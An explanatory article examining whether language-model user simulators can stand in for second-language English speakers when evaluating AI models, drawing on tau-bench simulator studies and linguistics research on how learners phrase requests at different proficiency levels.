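# Can simulated users stand in for second-language speakers when evaluating how helpful an AI assistant is?

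## How simulated users work and what it would mean for one to replace a person

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model that developers instruct to play the person talking to an AI assistant. The assistant receives the simulator's messages as though a person had typed them and replies until the conversation ends. A program or another model then scores the result. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons for using simulators, which are that recruiting people for every test is expensive and that comparisons made with people are difficult to repeat.

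Many people write to AI assistants in a second language, very often English. It is an open question whether a simulator can replace them in a test, because published research does not appear to have compared second-language speakers and simulators on the same tasks. An answer therefore has to draw on research that is rarely combined, from computer science on how closely simulators match people and from linguistics on how second-language speakers ask for things.

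### A test conversation, step by step

The most relevant comparisons of real and simulated users rely on τ-bench (tau-bench, for "tool-agent-user"), a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024 and describes its own benchmark as the de facto standard. Sierra has since published two successors, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. The τ³-bench release also fixed some of the original tasks, so older scores are partly based on tasks with known faults.

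Every task begins with an instruction that only the simulator receives. In one airline task, the instruction gives a customer's username and describes a concise person who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline cannot change the booking, the customer wants it cancelled and rebooked. The assistant has a policy document setting out what the company allows, and tools, which are functions that look up or alter records in a database of customers and orders. The two models then exchange messages. Between messages the assistant may call its tools, but the simulator sees only what the assistant reports. The conversation stops when the simulator signals that it has finished.

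Scoring is automatic. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a task counts as a success if the database ends in exactly the state the task's designers specified and the assistant's messages contain every piece of information the task called for. A program checks the messages by searching for the expected text. The success rate is the share of conversations that pass.

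*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o plays Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The simulator opens with a greeting and explains that the purifier is not working well. The assistant must verify the customer's identity before it touches an account, so it asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The simulator gives the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and volunteers that it does not remember the order number. The assistant looks up the account and finds the order. Store policy also requires an explicit yes before any change, and the simulator gives one, adding that it wants to return only the purifier and would like the refund through PayPal. The exchange takes three turns. The database check passes if the assistant then records that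 item, order and refund method, but it fails if the return includes a second item, however pleasant the conversation was.

A person given the same task typed only a name and ZIP code, got an authentication error, answered "I am not sure" when the assistant asked which order it was, and needed eight turns.

### What the score counts as help

Tests of this kind mostly measure helpfulness by the success rate, but some studies add ratings. After each conversation, Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant had completed the task, how efficient it was, whether it asked too many questions and how much effort the answers took. Participants also rated how human and how smooth the exchange felt, gave the assistant an overall rating and said whether they would use it again. Having another language model do the rating costs less. In *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a judge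 model scores each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, coherence, verbosity, relevance and faithfulness.

These measures can disagree badly. In the τ-bench conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected from people, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations officially scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. This is partly because a pass or fail score doesn't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal, and a sensible solution fails if it leaves the database in an unexpected state. The participants were not necessarily right each time, since a customer may be content with a return that the assistant filed against the wrong item if nothing in the chat revealed the mistake.

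That survey has no rating question about whether the person understood the replies, an omission that matters particularly for second-language speakers. The instruction also fixes the customer's goal in advance, in clear English. The database check doesn't measure how hard it was for the user to put that goal into words, or whether they gave up and settled for less, and the survey mostly doesn't either.

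### Who counts as a second-language speaker

A first language is one a person acquires in childhood. Linguists call any language learned after that a second language, even if it is the person's fourth. The term covers both a tourist who knows fifty words of English and a surgeon who has worked in English for thirty years, so any comparison has to account for proficiency.

The usual scale for language proficiency is the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe published in 2001. It has six levels: A1 and A2 for basic users, B1 and B2 for independent users, and C1 and C2 for proficient users. The framework describes each level by what a learner can do, and its descriptions of spoken dealings in shops and offices fit τ-bench fairly well. At A2, a learner can make a simple purchase by saying what they want and asking the price. At B1, they can return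 an unsatisfactory purchase or make a complaint. At B2, they can negotiate a solution to a dispute, such as one over who pays for damage to a flat. The framework also rates skills separately, and a person may well read at B2 and write at A2.

By that scale, the air purifier task is at B1 level, though the policy text an assistant might quote when refusing the request could be much harder. Proficiency therefore affects both what the user can write and what they understand of the reply. For example, store policy requires an explicit yes from the user, which the benchmark treats as informed consent. A learner who only half understood the assistant's summary may also type yes, and the assistant will then do something the learner did not want. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and a simulator with near-perfect English is unlikely to reveal it.

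The closest population in existing studies is speakers of other English varieties. An English variety is a community's established form of the language, such as Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian English, with shared conventions of vocabulary, grammar and politeness. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in those three countries, all of whom described themselves as at least proficient in English. Many people there learned English after another language and are second-language speakers in the strict sense, while others grew up with it. Either way, a fluent speaker of Nigerian English who phrases a request differently from an American is following a norm, and will presumably phrase it the same way next year. By contrast, a Korean learner at A2 may phrase it differently because they don't know the word "refund" or are carrying over a way of making requests from Korean, and both can change as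 they improve.

Results for variety speakers can therefore indicate whether a simulator works for people whose norms differ from those of mainstream American English. They are less useful for judging how it handles limited vocabulary, misreading or half-learned politeness. τ-bench tasks are also in English, and participants have to read a paragraph of English instructions before typing anything, which would discourage most beginners from taking part.

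Zhou, Hsu and colleagues evaluated simulators on an unusually broad collection of 351 real sessions from 348 users in 23 languages. But the language of a session alone is also not enough to identify second-language speakers, because someone writing in English or Spanish may have learned it at home or at school.

### Three meanings of "stand in"

Suppose the right learners have been found. "The simulator can stand in for them" might still mean any of the following.

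- **Resemblance:** the simulator talks like the person. It writes messages of similar length and directness, gives information at similar moments and reacts to mistakes in a similar way.
- **Outcome agreement:** the assistant succeeds and fails on the same tasks with the simulator as with people.
- **Ranking agreement:** if several assistants take the test, simulated and real users put them in the same order.

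Simulated users can resemble real people as a group or individually, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues measure the two separately. A group of simulated users can match a group of people on average, with the right share of short messages and complaints, while individual simulators pursue the wrong goal or drop a requirement that their real counterpart insisted on. This matters a good deal for learners, because an average over elementary (A2) and advanced (C1) speakers describes neither group.

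For outcomes, Seshadri and colleagues use a calibration error. They sort tasks into levels of difficulty and compute

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success rate with peopleᵢ − success rate with simulatorᵢ|

where i runs over the levels and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i. Splitting by difficulty keeps errors from cancelling out. Say an assistant completes 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones with a simulator, but 70% and 40% with people, and half the conversations fall at each level. The average is 55% in both cases, while the calibration error is 20 percentage points. The measure is still looser than the definition above. It compares rates within a level, so it can reach zero even if the simulator and the people fail on different tasks.

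Researchers usually measure ranking agreement with Kendall's τ, which is unrelated to the benchmark's name. It is the number of pairs of assistants that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

An invented example shows how the three can differ. Two assistants, A and B, are given ten return tasks, numbered 1 to 10. Assistant B writes long explanations that learners sometimes struggle to follow.

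| Who plays the customer | Writes like a learner | Tasks A completes | Tasks B completes | Outcomes that match the learners' | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | n/a | 1–6 | 1–5 | n/a | A |
| Simulator P | yes | 1–8 | 1–10 | 13 of 20 | B |
| Simulator Q | no | 1–5 | 1–6 | 18 of 20 | B |
| Simulator R | no | 1–10 | 1–9 | 12 of 20 | A |

Simulator P writes short sentences and omits articles, as the learners do, but it never misreads B's explanations, so B looks flawless. Simulator Q writes polished English and gets nearly every outcome right, but the assistants' results are so close that two errors reverse their ranking. Simulator R greatly overstates the success rate, with almost every attempt succeeding, but A still ranks above B.

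The three are logically linked in one way. If outcomes matched on every task and for every assistant, the rankings would match too. Studies with people fall far short of that condition. Seshadri and colleagues tested human users with only one assistant, as did Zhou, Sun and colleagues, so neither study can show whether people and simulators would rank several assistants the same way.

Research on search engines has found something like simulator R. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) trained a classifier to tell simulated search sessions from real ones, a common check of realism, and measured how well each simulator ranked ten artificial search systems. On one set of 1,257 real sessions, the simulator that the classifier detected most easily produced the best ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.96, while the one that came closest to passing as human scored 0.78. Over 48 runs, there was almost no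 correlation (0.09) between the classifier's score and ranking quality. A narrower measure predicted ranking quality better, as simulators that clicked about as far down the results page as people do tended to rank systems more accurately (an absolute correlation of 0.43). These simulators produced clicks and search queries, not requests to an assistant, so the figures do not carry over. The pattern still suggests that resemblance probably has to be checked on the particular behaviour that makes an assistant succeed or fail, and that a general impression of humanness is a poor guide.

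*AutoSim* (2026), a paper on conversational search, reports a similar result for personas, which are descriptions of the kind of person a simulator should play. Its simulator's satisfaction scores agreed with a reference ranking at 0.72 with the persona, while a judge model without a persona reached 0.79. When only the six systems closest in quality were compared, agreement dropped to 0.33 on the 2023 data but was 0.87 on the 2024 data. Simulator Q also made errors when systems were nearly tied.

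Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on assistants that produce documents, websites and other files, and found that none was best on every measure. The simulator that ranked the assistants most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the human users.

The kind of agreement a developer needs depends on the claim they want to make. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two assistants, provided the reference ranking comes from second-language speakers. The reference in *AutoSim* came from assessors at the US standards institute NIST, who judged the relevance of search results, so a simulator's agreement with them is not evidence about learners. A company that wants to promise its Polish customers a certain success rate in English needs outcome agreement, measured with Polish customers at known levels of English. A ranking can be correct even when both assistants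 fail the same A2 speakers, and a developer who relies on it will pick the better assistant without learning about those failures.

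## Four views on replacing second-language speakers with simulators

Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulated users. Most of their arguments come from work on other groups or with other aims, so applying them to second-language speakers requires a further inference.

### A simulator with the right language background is good enough

The argument for simulators begins with the expense of testing with real people. A company that wants to know how well its assistant serves A2 speakers of English has to find such people, test their English, pay them, and do it all again when the assistant changes. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on simulated students for AI tutors, calls recruiting a diverse student population "prohibitively expensive". Existing records can't replace recruitment either, because the median learner in the essay collection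 the paper uses had written only three essays.

Some groups are hard to recruit however much a study pays. According to *StabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark of language model instability, small changes of wording can destabilize a model, so it "seems imperative to simulate non-native speakers". The benchmark assigns each simulated user a first language at random from a list of 18, which includes Navajo, Ojibwe, Samoan and Quechua. Recruiting real people to cover that list would be a major project even for a large laboratory.

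Simulated users can also repeat a task without remembering earlier attempts, whereas a person who has returned an air purifier once already knows the procedure when they try a second assistant. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to give the same task to several simulated users who differ in traits such as trust or willingness to share information. In five of its six subject areas, every simulated user also continues from the same opening question and first reply. This controls the experiment well, but a study of learners could not copy it, because it fixes the message in which the user makes the request.

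The meaning of the "right language background" is less settled. In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that when a model was given information about a speaker's first language, most of the features they measured in its English moved closer to those of real learners. They had mainly educational uses in mind, such as conversation partners for language students, and did not argue that such a simulator is good enough to test an assistant.

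Builders of localized benchmarks come closer to that claim in practice. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, extend Sierra's customer-service tests to spoken calls in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. They want callers who follow local norms, not translated English personas. One Hindi caller speaks a fast mixture of Hindi and English, another speaks a patient, Urdu-influenced Hindi, and callers spell out names with "R for Rajdhani". Native speakers review the language rules, the voices and sample calls. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, is based on a similar objection, that machine translation makes the conversations unnatural.

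Reviewers who audited the calls in *τ-Multilingual* blamed the simulated caller for only 5 of 104 failures. The audit mainly showed that the simulator rarely spoiled a test, and a simulated caller can pass such an audit without behaving as real callers would. These benchmarks also cover people using the language of their own country. *SEATauBench* (2026), which covers five Asian languages, uses "L2", the usual abbreviation for a second language, to mean any target language other than English. Someone could apply the same method to learners by having Korean speakers of intermediate English write and review the rules for a simulated Korean customer who types in English. None of the three benchmarks includes such a customer.

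Supporters of this view don't have to claim that the simulator copies learners exactly, because a rough imitation might still reveal problems that a simulator writing fluent English would miss. Many companies would otherwise test only with the fluent simulator.

### Simulators for development, people for claims about users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found large differences between simulated and real users, yet they still recommend simulators for quick, repeatable experiments and for comparing many assistants. They object only when a company concludes from good simulation results that an assistant will serve its customers well. Those results show that the assistant handled one simulator's choices about when to share information and how to react to mistakes, but the company hasn't tested it with the customers themselves.

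According to Zhou, Sun and colleagues, developers who try to avoid this problem by using several simulators still need to check the results with people. They say agreement among simulators shows only that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) asked six language models to predict survey answers from 12 countries and tested whether disagreement among the models identified the bad predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.87 when the models predicted differences between two groups and 0.71 when they predicted a single group's answers. Agreement can't rule out an error that all six models share, because such an error produces no disagreement. If the error affects both groups equally, it cancels out when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's, which helps explain the higher score for differences.

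The same arithmetic supports using simulators to compare assistants. If a simulator overrates two assistants by the same amount, the better one still scores higher. This condition could easily fail when simulators stand in for learners. If every simulator understands explanations that learners misread, as simulator P did in the earlier example, the shared error favours only the assistant that writes those explanations, and adding more simulators will not reveal it.

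Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area. Developers would report whether the human results support the simulated ranking and main conclusions. Zerhoudi tests a more selective rule on existing survey data, using people only for the 20% of group comparisons on which the simulators disagree most.

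There is also an ethical case for this division. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with ADHD, argues that simulation can reduce the demands on such students and catch harmful designs before the students encounter them. It also warns that a simulator may play a stereotype very consistently, which can make the stereotype more believable. A simulated second-language learner who drops every article and apologises in every message would be an example.

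A human check only helps learners if learners take part in it. If one in ten participants in a check of 50 conversations is an A2 speaker, only five conversations will be with A2 speakers. If the assistant's success rate were 40% with them and 70% with everyone else, we would expect 2 successes in those five conversations instead of 3.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe their participants as mostly English-speaking and American, and they call for future benchmarks that test whether conclusions hold for other groups.

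### Good averages can hide who is badly served

Seshadri and colleagues are concerned with fairness. Simulated users may represent some groups better than others, so a benchmark can be roughly right overall and badly wrong for a minority. An invented case shows how large the error can be:

| Who uses the assistant | Share of users | Success rate with people | Success rate with the simulator | Error (percentage points) |
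|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers | 90% | 62% | 60% | 2 |
| A2 speakers | 10% | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| Everyone | 100% | 59.3% | 60% | 0.7 |

A developer who compares only the bottom row would call this simulator excellent. That comparison used enough real people but did not separate the groups.

A language model without further instructions seems to simulate a typical user, which is one reason to expect its errors to be uneven across groups. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reports that, when simulating privacy decisions, models without a persona assumed average attitudes and did poorly on people who were more protective of their data. Even with a persona, the heaviest users of AI remained the hardest to simulate. It is a plausible hypothesis that the same happens with language, since the typical user would presumably write fluent, polite and complete English.

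The problem may also grow as developers rely on the simulator. If they adjust an assistant until simulated customers succeed, the people who write like those customers benefit most. Because the benchmark score rises, nobody has a reason to look for people who write differently. Seshadri and colleagues add that simulation can draw attention to the assistant's mistakes while obscuring failures that begin with a user's misunderstanding. Such failures could be a large share of the total among learners.

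Their recommendations are moderate. They ask benchmark builders to use several simulators, compare the results with a diverse group of people where possible, and state the limits of simulation openly. Doing this thoroughly for learners would be expensive. The 18 first languages in *StabilityBench* and the three broad bands of the European proficiency scale make 54 groups. With about 40 participants in each, the number Seshadri and colleagues aimed for, a study would need about 2,160 people. Supporters of simulated learners can fairly reply that no company will pay for that each time it updates an assistant.

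### Change the wording and leave the speaker out

Testers can also check how an assistant responds to unusual wording without imitating anyone. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that an email assistant should not do less work because a user phrased the same request differently. A tester could write "Delete the last email from Dana" and "I don't think I need that last email from Dana any more", both of which should lead the assistant to delete the email. If it repeatedly does so only for the first request, the wording is responsible.

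Most of the effort goes into keeping the request the same. Chen and colleagues keep a rewritten request only if it preserves the names, numbers and dates and still asks for the same thing. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens apply a similar idea to fluency in *Lost in Translation* (2026). For their dataset, FABLE, a language model wrote English versions of real Chinese prompts at set levels of vocabulary, grammar, organisation and so on. They test only the first message of a conversation, partly because they consider realistic simulation of several turns unsolved.

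Personas make this kind of control difficult. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users can be confounded because changing one trait also changes other things about the user. For example, a tester might tell a simulator that its character is a Korean speaker with A2 English. The messages become simpler, but the character may also become more patient or drop a demand. If the assistant then does better or worse, the tester can't tell which change was responsible.

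Controlled rewriting reduces this problem but does not remove it. FABLE varies content among other qualities, and a prompt with thinner content may be a smaller request. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) uses a method halfway between rewriting and role-play, in which a model rewrites existing prompts in the voice of an invented person, with the aim of keeping the request the same. The method is meant to supply the non-native phrasing and switches between languages that ordinary synthetic users lack. Under a strict check, about three in four of the rewritten messages kept exactly the same request, and nearly all kept its core.

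The price of this approach is that it gives up any claim about how often real speakers write in a given way. Chen and colleagues call their rewritten requests "synthetic stress tests" and limit their conclusions to the behaviour of systems. To estimate the harm to a group of speakers, one would need

loss for the group = Σ (share of the group's requests in style s × loss caused by style s)

summed over the styles. A controlled test measures only the second factor. Suppose hints lower the success rate by 20 percentage points. If learners hint in 5% of their requests, the group loses one point overall, and if they hint in 40%, it loses eight. The test result is the same in both cases.

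A test of single messages also misses whatever goes wrong later, such as a mistaken "yes" to the assistant's summary.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about people and models, such as whether second-language speakers keep their request habits when they talk to a machine. A customer who would only hint at a refund in a shop may type "refund air purifier" to a chatbot. If most people do this, a simulator doesn't need to reproduce how they speak to shop assistants, and a stress test built on hints covers a rare case. If they keep their habits, the shares in the formula could be large and differ by first language.

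Where people do keep these habits, the view that a simulated learner is good enough depends on simulators reproducing them for each group being tested. Seshadri and colleagues give reasons to expect that simulators will do this for some groups and not others. A simulator's grammar mistakes are weak evidence that it reproduces the habits, because a model can leave out articles and still ask for things the way a fluent American would.

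It also matters whether wording changes outcomes. If assistants handled hints and commands equally well, a simulator with the wrong style could still produce the right success rate, and the main remaining concern would be whether users misunderstand the replies. If only some differences in wording matter, a simulator has to get those right but can be unrealistic in other ways, much like the search simulators that Zerhoudi tested.

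Finally, people disagree about whether the gap can be closed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced it for some groups by telling simulators to be less polite, but when Zhou, Sun and colleagues first tried a more realistic prompt, the overall match got worse. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, propose replacing labels such as "anxious customer" with target rates for features such as hedging, politeness and questions. They caution that a simulator can follow these targets and still sound unnatural. For learners, someone would first have to measure these rates. Yang and colleagues train their simulators on real learners' work, and for English writing they pooled records from 200 learners before adapting the model to individuals. Even if such a method worked, researchers would still have to collect writing from second-language speakers before a simulator could replace them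 in a test.

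## How second-language speakers make requests

Linguists have studied how people make requests in a second language for decades. *Interlanguage pragmatics* (Barron, 2012) begins its history of the field with a 1979 comparison of ten beginners and ten advanced learners of English whose first language was Arabic. Many later studies count how often learners use particular ways of asking. A developer would need such rates to build or check a simulated learner.

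### The parts of a request

Much of this research uses or adapts a coding scheme from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project. Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain published the scheme in 1984, and Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper gave a fuller account in 1989. The project described the requests of speakers from seven countries, according to Indiana University's short guide *Requests*.

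A coder first finds the core request, the smallest part of the message that could make the request on its own, then assigns it to one of nine strategies, grouped into three levels of directness. In the table's examples, a customer wants a shop to exchange a sweater for a larger one.

| Level | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Command | Exchange this sweater for a larger one. |
| Direct | Naming the act of asking | I'm asking you to exchange this sweater. |
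| Direct | Naming it in a softened form | I'd like to ask you to exchange this sweater. |
| Direct | Statement of obligation | You have to exchange this sweater. |
| Direct | "Want" statement | I want to exchange this sweater. |
| Conventionally indirect | Suggestion | How about exchanging this sweater? |
| Conventionally indirect | Question about ability, willingness or permission | Could you exchange this sweater? |
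| Hint | Strong hint | This sweater is too small. |
| Hint | Mild hint | My brother has grown a lot since Christmas. |

The wording of a direct request makes clear what the speaker wants. "Could you exchange this sweater?" is literally a question about whether the salesperson can do it, but English speakers use such questions as requests so often that hardly anyone takes them literally. With a hint, the salesperson has to infer what the speaker wants done. A strong hint at least mentions something involved in the request, here the sweater. The mild hint works only if the salesperson knows the sweater was a present for the brother.

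These levels measure how explicit a request is, not how polite it is. *Students Writing Emails to Faculty* (Biesenbach-Lucas, 2007) reports Blum-Kulka's argument that hints, the least explicit requests, can seem less polite than a "could you" question because the speaker shows little concern for being clear.

Speakers can also soften the wording of the core request itself. In "I was wondering if you could exchange this sweater", the past tense, the "-ing" form and the "if" clause all make the request more tentative. Adding "please", "just" or "possibly" also softens a request and requires much less grammar. Outside the core request, speakers can add supporting moves, such as saying "excuse me" to get attention, explaining that the sweater is too small, and apologising for the trouble. Because the directness levels apply only to the core request, a message can count as direct even if it is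 courteous and very long.

A beginner might ask for the exchange like this:

> This sweater small. More big size, please.

An intermediate learner might write:

> Excuse me. I bought this sweater yesterday, but it is small for me and I have a party on Saturday. I want to change it, so could you give me a bigger one?

Both messages are invented, but they follow patterns researchers have recorded. The beginner's first sentence would be a strong hint on its own. The second has no verb, and coders usually count such phrases as direct. The intermediate learner makes the request twice, first with a "want" statement and then with a question, after several supporting moves. Within the core requests, only the beginner's "please" and the choice of "could" over "can" soften the wording.

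### From "I want" to "could you"

Miura (2020), in *Criterial Pragmalinguistic Features of Requestive Speech Acts Produced by Japanese Learners*, studied almost exactly this situation. She used transcripts of a speaking test in which an interviewer played a shop assistant and the learner played a customer. Learners at the two lowest levels, A1 and A2, had to buy something, while B1 learners had to get an exchange or a refund. The percentages below are shares of all core requests, excluding hints.

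| | A1 | A2 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 68 | 114 | 66 |
| All direct requests | 65.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| "I want" | 26.3% | 28.6% | 17.1% |
| "I would like" | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Phrases without a full sentence | 17.9% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Commands | 4.4% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| "Can", "could" or "may" questions | 7.5% | 10.3% | 37.6% |

Beginners said things like "More large size" and "I take it". Intermediate learners said things like "So, could you change to another new products?", which has mistakes but is a conventional English request. Plain commands were uncommon at every level.

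The change of task makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from proficiency, because a customer who is about to spend money has less reason to be careful than one who wants money back. Miura acknowledges this problem, and the detailed counts suggest that it is serious. She added two shopping categories to the indirect group, questions like "Do you have any jacket?" and statements like "I'll take it", which account for most of the indirect requests at A1 and A2. Without them, indirect requests make up about 8% of the total at A1, 12% at A2 and 55% at B1, so almost the whole increase comes between A2 and B1, where the task changes.

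Better evidence that directness falls as proficiency rises comes from Kenneth Rose's 2000 study of 524 primary-school pupils in Hong Kong. Eskin describes the study in a review of this research, *Interlanguage Pragmatic Development and L2 Request Behavior*. Three groups of children did the same task, in which they saw cartoons and recorded a suitable request in English and in Cantonese. Indirect forms made up 35% of the English requests in the lowest group, 86% in the middle group and 96% in the highest. In Cantonese, about 90% of requests were indirect in every group. The youngest children therefore already knew how to ask indirectly, and most likely did so less often in English because they didn't know enough of the language.

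Kasper and Rose proposed in 2002 that learners pass through five stages. At first they rely on single words and the situation, as in "Me no blue". They then memorise whole phrases, such as "Let's eat breakfast", without being able to vary them. In the third stage they take these phrases apart to build their own sentences, and "can you" questions become common. Later they add softeners and more complex grammar, and finally they adjust the request to the person and the size of the favour. The proposal draws on three long-term studies that followed only four people in total, three of them children. Eskin notes that the last two stages remain speculative for adults in formal settings.

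### Few softeners, many reasons

Learners who have mastered "could you" still tend to use little of the grammar that native speakers use to soften a request. In a role-play study by Göy, Zeyrek and Otcu (2012), summarised by Eskin, native English speakers used grammar to soften 95% of their requests to a professor. Upper-intermediate Turkish students did so in 14% of their requests, and beginners in 2%.

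The gap between native speakers and learners depends heavily on whom they are asking. When the same native speakers spoke to a waiter, only 3% of their requests contained grammatical softening, compared with 2% for upper-intermediate learners. If people treat a customer-service assistant more like a waiter than a professor, such softening may hardly distinguish learners from native speakers. A simulator that made all its native speakers' requests elaborate and all its learners' requests blunt would then exaggerate the difference.

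In *Too many words*, Blum-Kulka and Olshtain (1986) compared requests by native speakers and learners of Hebrew. Learners often wrote longer requests, mainly because they added more reasons and other supporting moves. Requests were short at lower proficiency levels, longest at a fairly high intermediate level, and closer to native speakers' length at advanced levels. Blum-Kulka and Olshtain treated the extra length as a possible communication failure in its own right, since more explanation can weaken a request or make the hearer impatient.

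Learners may add extra explanation to be polite when they can't phrase a question delicately, or to make sure the other person understands both the request and the reason for it. A language model that makes a learner's messages shorter and simpler at every level below fluency would not reproduce this middle stage, when requests are longer.

### A year abroad

*Developing spoken requests during UK study abroad* (Economidou-Kogetsidis and Halenko, 2022) followed ten Japanese exchange students at B2 level through an academic year at a British university. In months 1, 5 and 8, the students spoke to animated characters playing university staff on a computer, asking, for example, to change rooms or extend a deadline. Two students missed the last session.

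Statements such as "I want" and "I'd like" made up 80% of the direct requests in the first month, 73% in the fifth and 79% in the eighth. These figures can make the students seem blunter than they were. In 45% of cases, the students combined two strategies in one turn, as in "I want to move accommodation so could you help me with this?", and the researchers counted each half as a separate request. A salesperson or an AI assistant would presumably interpret the two halves together.

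Softening inside the request increased from 5 instances in the first session to 22 in the last. The last session had fewer students, so the rate rose from about one instance in every twelve answers to almost one in every two. The word "please" made up more than half of the year's instances. Students used far more supporting moves throughout, about 2.5 per answer at the start and 2.7 at the end. More complex forms such as "I'm wondering if I could" first appeared in the final session, but only a few students used them, and most of the group changed very little.

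Other studies in Economidou-Kogetsidis and Halenko's review report clearer progress. Advanced German learners at a British university stopped using commands over nine months. Thirty-five Japanese high-school students in New Zealand and Canada moved from direct to conventionally indirect requests during a ten-month stay. By contrast, 17 German high-school students in Canada already used more "can you" and "would you mind" questions than native speakers did, and they used even more supporting moves by the end of their stay. So neither time abroad nor proficiency level is enough to predict how a particular learner will ask.

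### Requests by email

Email requests resemble typed prompts more closely than the other requests linguists have studied. In both, the writer composes the message alone, can revise it before sending and can't see how the reader reacts. But most of this research is about students writing to people who grade their work, and students may well approach a chatbot differently.

Biesenbach-Lucas analysed 533 emails that graduate students sent to one professor at an American university. Native speakers wrote 382 of them, and students from Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Thailand wrote the other 151. The students wanted an appointment, comments on a draft or more time for an assignment. She rates the second-language students' English as low-advanced.

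Both groups mostly made direct requests for appointments, and both relied more on conventionally indirect requests when asking for an extension. The native speakers also often hinted. A student who writes "Attached is a draft of my grammar lesson plan" hasn't asked for anything, but a professor who knows the course will understand that the student wants comments. The second-language students hinted much less often than the native speakers when they wanted an extension. Biesenbach-Lucas suggests they may not have known how to write a hint that suited the situation.

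The difference in softening varied with the type of request and the type of softener. Native speakers used grammatical softening in 85.5% of their appointment requests, compared with 59.2% for the second-language students. For ext requests the rates were almost equal, at 58.1% and 57.1%, though only 20 of the second-language emails asked for an extension. The learners' rates are much higher than in the Turkish study, perhaps partly because Biesenbach-Lucas counts "could" and "would like" as grammatical softeners. Softening words appeared in 73.8% of the second-language students' requests for comments on a draft, compared with 49.6% of the native speakers'. The second-language students particularly favoured "please", which Biesenbach-Lucas thinks they may have used more to mark the sentence as a request than to soften it.

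Her earlier research also found that second-language students sometimes included so many pleasantries that the purpose of the email was hard to find. Even a direct request can therefore be hard to find in a message.

Economidou-Kogetsidis (2011), in *Please answer me as soon as possible*, found that Greek-speaking students in Cyprus who emailed university staff in English were often very direct, left out greetings and closings, and used few softening words. They were most direct when asking for information. She argues that lecturers could find such emails impolite and refuse the request.

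A later collection, *Mr Paul, please inform me accordingly*, contains 200 emails that students with B1 to C2 English sent to 11 lecturers in Cyprus. About 60% opened with a formal address, such as "Dear Dr Brown", and 7% had no greeting. In 36 emails, the student combined a title with a first name, as in "Mr Paul". This form is common and acceptable in Greek, so the students very probably carried it over into English.

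### What learners carry over from their first language

Linguists use the term pragmatic transfer for applying the conventions of a first language when speaking a second. It can help when the two languages work the same way and cause misunderstandings when they don't. Jenny Thomas distinguished two kinds of pragmatic failure in 1983, and researchers still use the distinction.

In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker judges the situation correctly but chooses wording that has an unintended effect in the second language. For example, a customer may know that asking for a refund calls for tact but write "I want my money back, please", believing that "please" makes it polite enough. Better knowledge of English phrases would solve this.

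Sociopragmatic failure comes from a different understanding of the situation. A customer who grew up where shops never take back opened goods may apologise at length for a return that the shop regards as routine, or may not ask at all, even if his English is excellent. Economidou-Kogetsidis and Halenko also see sociopragmatic failure in a 1990 study in which Japanese students wrote requests such as "Give me back my Y5000". The students used forms that suit Japanese but are too direct in English, and they did not adjust their wording to the other person or the size of the favour. In practice the two kinds of failure overlap, and Eskin quotes a critic who considers them the ends of a scale. It is often impossible to tell from an email alone whether the writer didn't know a softer phrase or saw no need for one.

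Kasper applied the same division to transfer in 1992. A learner can carry over a form of words, like "Mr Paul", or an idea about who deserves deference. Economidou-Kogetsidis and Halenko illustrate the second with a 1993 study by Tomoko Takahashi and Leslie Beebe. When correcting someone in English, Japanese learners in the study varied their style according to the other person's status more than Americans did, as they would in Japanese.

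Researchers disagree about whether transfer increases or decreases as learners improve. In 1987 Takahashi and Beebe proposed that it increases, because learners need a good command of English before they can express Japanese ideas of politeness in it. Their data on refusals did not clearly confirm this. But in a 1996 study of apologies by Maeshiba, Yoshinaga, Kasper and Ross, intermediate Japanese learners of English transferred more than advanced ones where the two languages differed.

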